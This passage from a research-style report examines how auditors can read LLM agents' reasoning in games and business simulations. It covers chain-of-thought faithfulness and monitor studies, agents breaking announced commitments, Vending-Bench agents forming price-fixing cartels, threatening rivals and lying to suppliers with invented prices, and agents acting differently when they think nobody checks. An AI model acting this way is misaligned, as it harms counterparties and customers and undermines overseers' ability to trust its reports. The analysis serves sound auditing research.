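Giving the agent a rule without asking it to show its reasoning had no reliable effect. Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions with the rule-only prompt, compared with 53.1% with the bare prompt and 61.0% when it reasoned step by step. However, the rule allowed either a call or a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise when the difference was more than 0.05, so an agent could follow the rule and still be marked wrong.

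The difference between Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner matters more for an audit. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely broke the rule and more often misjudged its equity, usually by underestimating it. Wang excluded the 38% of its answers that left out the labelled lines. An auditor who has learned where one model's explanations tend to go wrong should not expect another model's to go wrong in the same place.

The method suits any game in which an agent can put its reasons into numbers. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an agent that expects its rival to cooperate with probability 0.9 should expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. If it writes down these figures and then cooperates, its explanation has left something out. In a repeated game, the omission might be the effect on later rounds, which the auditor can then ask about.

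### Influences that the trace leaves out

An explanation can be consistent and still omit the real reason. Researchers look for such omissions by changing something in the prompt, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the trace mentions what they altered. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two 2023 studies that shaped this work. Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues shortened traces, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task.

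Lanham and colleagues measure how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. A capable model that can answer an easy question without the trace may score badly, even if nothing in the trace is false. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined the measure because the original results came from a single family of models, in which a mid-sized model had appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

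Despite these doubts, people still treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 out of 27.

Young's study is one of the broadest so far. It tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, the reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

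How often models acknowledged a hint in their traces depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a hint about unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% for an expert's supposed opinion, and 35.5%, the lowest, for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last result is a concern for competitions because an adaptive agent's prompt is full of its own earlier choices. An agent might keep its price at 10 mainly because it charged 10 last time, but give a reason about demand. Young tested exam questions, though, so the percentages may be different in a pricing game.

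The judge also affects the result. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same material. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the judge's name and instructions.

What the auditor can see matters even more. By a rough keyword count, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and never in its answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out simply because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, not to explain it. Either way, an organiser who receives only the agent's final text would miss most of these acknowledgements.

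### When the task requires written reasoning

The evaluation organisation METR objected that such tests use cues so simple that a model can use them without writing about them. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers gave models clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. Some of the 131 clues were trivial. Others required reasoning, such as an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser.

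The researchers then looked at 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In only three runs did the trace plausibly neither show the main steps nor mention the clue. This standard is looser than Young's, because a trace passes if it shows the working, even if it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning that they used the clue, even when the clues were difficult.

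METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect from the trace whether a clue had been used, without showing it the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without clues. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 decisions in a large competition depended on a forbidden signal, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

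METR's task may have made detection easier than it would be in a game. A model that gives the correct answer to a problem it cannot solve leaves a visible gap in its working, but a bidding agent that acts on a rival's secret signal can easily find an ordinary commercial reason for its bid. METR also used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

In an October 2026 reply, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues challenge the idea that a model's reasoning is always revealing when the model needs it to answer correctly. They gave models difficult classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a reasoning trace, so the trace could not merely justify an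 answer the model already had.

They then removed one fact from the record and sampled 1,000 traces with and without it. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and $p_0$ the share without it. When $p_1$ is larger, the fact must have influenced at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses, assuming that the other evidence leads to the answer no more often when the fact is present. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 38% without it, for example, then $R$ = 0.12 / 0.50 = 24%. Its traces should use the fact as a reason in at least 24% of the correct answers. Merely repeating it from the record does not count.

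For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses, and a record entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning traces almost never included either as a reason. A follow-up test introduced the fact only at the point where the trace had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come from a gradual shift in the reasoning before that point.

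This is compatible with METR's result. Deciphering a clue takes several steps of its own, which show up in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps that are mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable when an influence needs enough consecutive steps of its own. They have not yet tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. If they are right, a poker trace is more likely to reveal a calculation of the odds than a slight reluctance to challenge a particular opponent.

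Organisers could use the same method on a disputed decision. They would remove the rival's name or last message from the prompt, then check whether the bids change and whether the rival ever appears as a reason in the traces. This requires readable traces but no access to the model's internals. It takes too much computation for routine use, since the experiments took about 5,000 hours on specialised processors.

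Necessary reasoning can also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid traces, especially on harder problems. An entrant who wants to repeat a successful strategy should therefore check the argument in the trace as well as the result.

### How the trace affects the action

Other experiments alter the trace itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models to discourage them from including an item that appeared in over 99% of their normal answers. The item's inclusion rate fell by between 73 and 92 percentage points. Traces can therefore affect what a model does, although this experiment tested answers to queries, not moves in a game.

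Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested this on an agent with no rival, which had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision, in which the agent had made a different move. When the model then had to choose immediately, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the added reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for that prompt. Adding a single sentence that recommended the second-best move also changed most choices, though less often when the model already strongly favoured its first choice.

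The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose a move at each one. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (short pieces of text). Much of the later reasoning therefore came after the choice, so an auditor who reads only the closing argument may be reading a justification for a move already chosen.

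The agent also sometimes chose the wrong move despite knowing the relevant facts. In three examples, it chose to walk into a wall, yet when the researchers asked, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way. A correct answer to a question about the game is weak evidence that the agent used that knowledge in its decision.

### What asking for reasons does to the decision

Asking an agent to reason visibly can change the behaviour that the auditor wants to explain. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. Competing agents often face similar choices, such as whether to enter an auction. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent.

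| Model | Score without visible reasoning | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give the decision directly | 0.620 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.462 | 0.501 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.436 | 0.288 |

Reasoning helped the untrained Qwen model a great deal, because without it the model spoke at almost every opportunity. But the directly trained version, which gave no reasons, made the best decisions of the four. When the researchers switched on its reasoning, its score fell well below that of the untrained model. Further training of the reasoning version brought no clear improvement.

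Visible reasoning also changed how readily the models acted. GPT-5.1 spoke when it should have stayed silent 47% of the time without reasoning and 73% of the time with it. Untrained Qwen became less ready to speak, and the share of moments it missed when it should have spoken rose from 3% to 58%. These rates are consistent with a total of only 38 cases for Qwen and perhaps as few as 16 for GPT-5.1, so the size of the changes is uncertain. Still, adding "explain your reasoning" to a prompt may make a player bolder or more timid, so organisers should compare results with and without the request before a tournament.

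Mendi and Bent also found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Interrupting the usual format was enough to push the model back towards speaking all the time. When the researchers allowed for this, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. Tests that remove reasoning from an agent's trace, including the sentence-removal tests that researchers have used in repeated games, therefore need a comparison with filler to separate the two effects.

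In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had copies of the same model bargain and coordinate in three negotiation games, with and without reasoning, in English, German and Italian. With reasoning on, GPT-5's average score rose from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at roughly four times the cost. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 35.7 to 15.1, but its reasoning version was trained separately, so the extra training may have caused the drop.

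### Reasoning in another language

In the same experiments, the open-weight models negotiated in German or Italian but reasoned almost entirely in English, which is a practical problem for anyone reading the traces. Their reasoning matched the language of the game in only 6% of German cases and 3% of Italian ones. Some traces were hard for any reader to follow. In one German game, the Llama model mixed eight languages while working out which items to keep.

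Claude 4's reasoning matched the language of the task in 84% of cases in both German and Italian. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models keep to the language of the task, but Claude 4 was the only one whose reasoning they could examine. Claude 4 models return summaries of their reasoning, so the German and Italian text may reflect the language of the summary rather than of the reasoning.

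A trace in English is no less faithful, but it is harder to use for a German negotiator who wants to know why an offer failed, and a search for German keywords would find almost nothing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a suitable check of whether a person can follow the trace and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required. It treats faithfulness separately. An organiser can store the original alongside a translation and have a bilingual reader compare a sample. Telling the agent to reason in German would be another change to the prompt and might also alter its offers.

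## Comparing private plans, statements to rivals and actions

Competing agents often announce bids, promise to keep prices up or offer a truce before they act. An auditor can then compare what an agent planned, what it told its rivals and what it did. If an agent plans to undercut a rival, promises not to and then undercuts it, its plan matches its action, so the auditor can detect the deception only by checking the message too.

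### Three records of one decision

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents play a ten-round game with three stages in each round. Each agent first writes a private plan covering its intended action, its announcement and how it will react to the others. The agents then make public announcements in turn, and each sees the earlier ones. Finally, every agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action. Making an announcement does not reduce an agent's payoff, and agents don't have to do what they announced. After the results, each agent rates the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings go into its next planning prompt.

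In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. The table sorts ten invented decisions from this game.

| Planned order | Announced order | Actual order | Class | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest | 4 |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to deceive, but kept its word | 1 |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive deviation | 1 |
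| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception | 4 |

The commitment-breaking rate is the share of all decisions in which the action differs from the announcement:

$$\text{breaking rate} = \frac{\text{decisions with action} \neq \text{announcement}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

The premeditation rate is the share of those broken announcements that already differed from the private plan:

$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{decisions with action} \neq \text{announcement and announcement} \neq \text{plan}}{\text{decisions with action} \neq \text{announcement}}$$

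In the example, five of the ten agents broke their word, so the breaking rate is 50%. Four of those five had planned to, so the premeditation rate is 80%.

When there are more than two possible actions, an auditor should add to the formula the requirement that the action matches the plan. Suppose an agent plans to contribute nothing to a shared fund, announces 5 tokens and then contributes 2. Without the added requirement, the formula classifies this as premeditated, even though the agent had not planned to contribute 2 tokens and the paper's text excludes such cases.

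The second class can also mislabel an honest agent. An agent might plan to order a cheap dish, hear four others announce expensive ones, say that it will do the same, and then do so. The method classifies this as intended deception because the announcement differs from the plan, although the agent changed its mind and kept its word. Comparing the announcement with the one the agent had planned to make, which is already in its private plan, would distinguish deception from a change of mind.

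### Breaking rates in six games

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. They ran 126 conditions, 18 with five copies of one model and 108 with a mix of two models. Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds with five agents, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds. The table shows how often agents in single-model groups broke their announcements, with the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated in brackets.

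| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (almost 100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (almost 100%) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing ruins a shared lake | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must give up a reward or all lose | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
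| Public Goods: players pay into a fund that all share | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

The rates range from 0 to 98.6%, and each model's behaviour varied greatly between games. Llama had the highest rate of the three in El Farol and by far the lowest in the Tragedy of the Commons. A single "honesty score" for a model would therefore be of little use for predicting its behaviour in an untested game.

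In the four conditions where agents broke their word most often, they had planned to do so in more than 90% of cases. Over all 18 conditions, they had planned about 79% of broken announcements. The main exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Its agents had rarely planned to break their word, but the rate at which they broke it rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% from the fourth. They may have been reacting to what the others announced.

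The plans can also explain a result that looks like bad luck. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98% of the Llama agents promised to volunteer and then didn't. No one volunteered, so every group got the worst payoff. Copies of one model can make the same mistake together, each relying on the others to volunteer.

Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation because a private plan is generated text and may not faithfully reflect the agent's reasoning. Another reason for caution is that the prompt for the final action repeats the agent's private plan, so an agent that merely continues from that text will also look premeditated. The same prompt includes a request for the agent's "ACTUAL action" and a note that the choice is private, which may suggest that the agent is expected to break its announcement. An organiser could test both effects by leaving the plan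 out of the final prompt and using more neutral wording.

### The same breaking rate with opposite behaviour

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5 units of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment but pays only a fifth of the extra cost, or 1.20. Switching therefore adds 3.80 whatever the others order, so the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to order the expensive dish.

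GPT-5.2 and Llama had almost the same breaking rates in this game, at 96.7% and 98.4%. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, earning 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 on average. An auditor who saw only the breaking rates would call both groups deceptive, but the Llama agents' false announcements hid cooperation. The Llama agents' own records didn't help them notice this cooperation. They gave one another an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5, even though all of them kept the bill low.

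A falling breaking rate can mislead in the same way, because agents can keep their word without cooperating. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. The average contribution can be worked out from the payoffs, since each token put into the fund raises the group's total payoff by half a token. By the last round, the Claude agents were contributing about 2.1 of their 5 tokens. The GPT-5.2 agents were contributing almost nothing, but had become honest about it.

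### Groups with two models

The records are harder to interpret when organisers compare different models, as they usually want to. When a single Llama agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while the Claude agents earned 2.62. In Shi and colleagues' view, this is because Llama takes an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as talk that need not be followed.

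The payoffs fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which Llama orders cheap dishes whatever the other agents announce. In groups made up only of Llama agents, it ordered cheap even when everyone had announced expensive dishes. An agent that always ordered cheap would lose to GPT and Claude in the same way, and it would also score well on the study's measure of compliance, which checks whether an agent's action matches what another agent announced. Changing the other agents' announcements while keeping everything else the same would show which explanation is right.

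The exploitation also depended on the mix of models in the group. Two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, compared with about 1.53 for the GPT agents. A tournament that tested only one mix could easily mislead readers about which models exploit others.

### Price agreements between vending machines

In the three-stage games, each agent plans, speaks and acts at set points. In a simulated business, agents can write to rivals at any time, and a promise about prices may cover several weeks. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the best-known example, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is ranked by its final bank balance. In the Arena version, competing agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

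In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 made a price agreement that collapsed. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. According to Reece (2026), who quotes a TechCrunch article, Sol proposed that nobody sell it for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

The gain from that one cent can be large, because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose the three machines sell a total of 300 bottles a day. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 and makes $65 in profit. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it could sell all 300 and make $192, while the others sell nothing. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales did drop to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the move, which it called competitive and not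 fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a penalty.

The emails and prices prove that Sol broke the agreement, but not that it already planned to when it proposed the price floor. Proving that would require Sol's full reasoning from before the proposal, which OpenAI withholds. Sol might have agreed in good faith and seen the opportunity to break the agreement a moment later.

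Counts of broken promises also need to be compared with the number of promises made. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. Without the number of truces each model joined, these counts don't show which model broke truces at the highest rate. An agent that breaks 11 of 20 truces keeps its word more often than one that joins two and breaks both.

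### Agents that recognised collusion

The Arena logs are particularly useful because agents sometimes state what they are doing. In an early case, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' February 2026 post on the model. Futurism adds that the model directed rivals to expensive suppliers and celebrated in its notes when the price of water rose to $3.

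Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a more hesitant agent. Before joining a price agreement, Opus 4.8 considered whether this was collusion that others might report. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". When another agent cut its prices, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war, saying that it and its partner had larger reserves.

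Claude Fable 5 contradicted itself about price-fixing within a single run, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor. It thought the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs interprets this as the model rationalising behaviour it knows is wrong.

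That may be correct, but an auditor should first check whether the earlier statement was still in the agent's context. A year of business fills the context many times over, and the software then replaces older text with a condensed version. If the agent's ruling on price-fixing was lost this way, its later behaviour is inconsistent but not hypocritical. A phrase such as "plausible deniability" could also come from the model that summarised Fable 5's reasoning rather than from Fable 5 itself.

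Andon Labs also compared how often Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 colluded. Fable 5 started every cartel in the five Arena runs of its first test. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

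Opus 5 continued the pattern in July. It recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors or dividing up the products, TechRepublic reports. By September, its successor Opus 5.5 was avoiding collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had played six Arena games and had suggested or entered a cartel in every one. Opus 5.5 played four, weighed up colluding some thirty times and decided against it each time. The two models faced different rivals, which may account for some of the difference.

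Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers, and in one case its private reasoning shows how it produced the false numbers. It assumed that the prices it had agreed with one supplier were about 1.2 times a benchmark, and it set its counter-offer at 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 79% of what it had really paid (0.95 / 1.2 ≈ 0.79). It then told another supplier that these lower figures were roughly the prices it had been charged for months. An auditor who had only the email might suspect a mistake, but could trace the numbers through the reasoning and confirm from the order history that they were false.

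Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. The rule suits any competition because it separates lying from forgetting. It works best for statements about facts, since a promise about a future price is neither true nor false when the agent makes it. For promises, the auditor must instead compare the agent's private plan with its announcement.

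### What the agents wrote about the simulation

Several of these agents wrote that they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify their decisions. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model worked out that its business was simulated. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Opus 4.8 justified coordinating by email by saying that "this sim" allowed it, and Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

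The awareness could also make an agent more careful. Opus 4.8 once decided against colluding because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also refused but wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If these stated reasons are the models' real ones, Opus 4.8 may collude once it believes that nobody is checking, while Sonnet 4.5 should still refuse. An organiser can test this by removing the reporting tool and running the game again.

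According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled the benchmark's own paper, including how the benchmark models demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customer complaints for test questions, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was partly right, because the benchmark's description does mention dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. It also placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. From the orders alone, a reader might conclude that the agent was bad at business, but its writing suggests that it was trying to avoid a trap.

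### High prices without an agreement

The Arena cartels left emails behind, but pricing agents can also reach high prices without communicating, which is called tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave LLM agents harmless-sounding instructions in everyday language, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording made this much more or less likely.

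The researchers had no messages to read, so they read what the agents wrote for themselves and found that a wish to avoid price wars helped keep prices up. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes how they also reset agents and implanted written plans in them. Implanting plans gives stronger evidence than the agents' own remarks because it tests whether the plan affects the price. As with the altered poker profiles, though, it does not show that the same plan caused the high prices that agents set by themselves.

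Economists also distinguish between a high price and collusion. In a cartel, a firm keeps its price up because its rivals would punish a cut. In the vending machine case, Sol's one-cent cut would have earned it $192 in one day instead of $65, a gain of $127. Opus 5 matched the new price. With Kimi matching too, Sol would have earned $64 a day, only $1 less than before the cut, so matching does almost nothing to deter cheating. If the rivals had gone down to $1.60 and Sol had followed, it would have made $10 a day, $55 less than before the cut. Three days of that would have cost it $165, more than the $127 it gained.

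*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* points out that if no agent ever undercuts, prices cannot show whether the others would retaliate. A plan that reads "if they cut, we cut harder" suggests that they would. The direct test is to force one agent to undercut and see whether the others retaliate.

Perfectly faithful reasoning can also fail to expose collusive pricing. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared what pricing agents claimed to consider with what governed their prices. GPT-5's account matched its behaviour best when three firms competed, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. An agent can truthfully write that it watches its rivals, protects its margin and avoids provoking a price war, and a monitor would find no agreement in that account.

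A regulator may not need to know an agent's reasons. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that the authorities cannot read executives' minds either, and that they pursue firms for what they do. In its experiments, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient LLM agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Sustained collusion did not develop when LLM agents faced Q-learning agents, which learn prices by trial and error. A regulator could use findings like these to make collusion less likely without knowing what any agent intended. Reasons still matter to the firm that runs the agent, which has to decide what to change, and to anyone who must judge whether the agent will do the same elsewhere.

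### Pricing agents under supervision

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez (2026) had two agents set prices repeatedly under a simulated regulator, which either only logged their prices, asked once for a revision, or vetoed prices it considered too high. The best method depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it, and GPT-5.4 mini's stayed above it under all three methods.

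Each agent wrote private notes, a public justification for its price, and an answer to a fixed question about its own conduct. Anto and Vazquez used the notes to work out how each model had interpreted the price cap. DeepSeek treated it as a target to overshoot, and GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. Claude Sonnet 4 complied most exactly, but its notes gave the wrong reason, describing the capped price as if Claude had discovered it in the market. A firm that believed those notes might remove the regulator's cap and expect the price to stay the same.

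The study distinguishes two ways the agents' writing can mislead. In cosmetic compliance, the public justification leaves out a strategy that appears in the private notes, so comparing the two exposes it. In the other case, even the private notes do not make the strategy clear, so comparing the texts does not help. Of the three kinds of text, answers to the fixed question were the cleanest, but none reliably revealed how an agent had understood the rule. Anto and Vazquez attribute this to the agent writing each text for its own use, not for an auditor. This is one reason other researchers look for signs of collusion in a model's internal activity.

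An organiser can still learn something by asking agents a short, fixed question in every round, such as "Did your rival's expected reaction affect this price?" This takes little effort, and a program can count the answers. Even if no single answer can be trusted, changes in the answers are worth comparing with changes in price.

### When an explanation is cheap talk

An agent can also use an explanation to influence rivals who read it. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and does not have to be true. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes the classical prediction that players with conflicting interests will send uninformative messages, which theorists call "babbling".

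A vending machine agent that plans to keep its price at $2.15 tries to convince its rivals that it will. An agent that plans to undercut them tries to convince them of the same thing, because its plan works only if they keep their prices up. Both make the same promise and give the same reasons, so a rival can't tell from the promise which plan the sender has.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that talk can be informative when the players want the same thing. In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that plans to work hard wants the others to know it, because it gains if they work hard too. An agent that plans to do nothing earns zero whatever it says, so no agent gains from lying. In this game, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to all 1,000 of its announcements and earned the highest possible payoff. GPT-5.2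 broke its announcements in 15% of cases and Llama in 25%, so incentives do not entirely determine whether agents do what they say.

Past behaviour can also make talk credible in repeated games, since a liar risks its reputation. But agents may give messages too much weight and believe a rival even when they know its motives. An explanation addressed to rivals therefore gives an auditor weak evidence of an agent's reasons whenever the agent would gain from being believed. Private notes are better evidence, as long as the agent does not expect anyone who can punish it to read them.

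### What checking a claim adds

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes making part of an explanation checkable. In its simulation, one GPT-4.1 agent, the Trader, proposes a financial position, and another, the Risk Manager, approves or rejects it. Only the Trader has access to the position's real purpose and risks, so the Risk Manager has to rely on what the Trader reports. The Trader may send a short text together with four claims in a fixed form: whether it is hedging (reducing an existing risk) or speculating, whether the risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident it is. The Risk Manager audits the proposal with probability $q$, comparing some or all of the claims with the facts.

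Suppose that a Trader gains $V$ if a forbidden position is approved and loses $L$ if an audit exposes it. If the chance of detection is $p$, lying earns on average

$$(1-p)V - pL$$

If an honest report costs as much to write as a false one, lying stops paying when this falls to zero, which happens at

$$p \geq \frac{V}{V+L}$$

If an undetected lie gains the sender 1 and a detected lie loses 2, the chance of detection must be at least one third for lying to have no expected gain. A false message then risks a loss, so the reader has a reason to believe what would otherwise be cheap talk.

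The researchers focused on proposals that were within the limits but close to them. The Risk Manager approved at most about 9% of these proposals without claims and more than 96% with claims. At an audit probability of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff rose from 0.13 to 1.61 per proposal. Approvals of forbidden positions stayed at about 1% or less in every setting.

Much of the first result follows from the experiment's rules, which told the Risk Manager to reject borderline proposals that came without checkable claims, so silent Traders were bound to do badly. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test ordinary explanations without fixed claims, so it is unclear how much the structure adds beyond the information itself.

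The evidence for deterrence is even weaker. With the gain from lying raised to 2 and the penalty cut to 1, the formula required a detection rate of at least two thirds. Only 30% of proposals were audited, so detection could not exceed 30%, and a Trader that cared only about its payoff should have lied. But forbidden approvals stayed at 0.4%. Even in the basic setting, 30% is just below the required third, and approval rates were just as high with no audits. The Trader was probably honest more because of GPT-4.1's ordinary habits than because of the threat of an audit. A model that lies as readily as some of the vending agents would be a better test of deterrence.

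The design is still useful for competitions, particularly when agents make factual claims. The organiser could require an Arena agent that says its supplier charges $1.00 for a soda to attach the invoice, and could then check a random sample. A promise to keep a price at $2.15 can't be checked until the agent has kept or broken it. The organiser could instead let the agent hand over a binding rule, such as a program that sets its price, or hold a deposit that the agent forfeits if it charges less. In a pricing game, either method would also make a cartel easier to enforce.

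## Reading an agent's beliefs from the model's internal activity

Anto and Vazquez's pricing agents wrote nothing that reliably revealed how they had understood the rules. An organiser who runs an open-weight model can also look for the missing information in the model's internal activity. This is easiest when the organiser knows a fact that the agent has to guess, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card. The organiser can then compare the truth with the agent's verbal belief (what the model answers when asked) and its internal belief (the estimate that a small classifier extracts from that activity).

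### Training a linear probe

For every token of text, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use as input. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model discussed below, has 48 layers that each produce 5,120 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. To estimate the probability that an opponent is of a certain type, it computes

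$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

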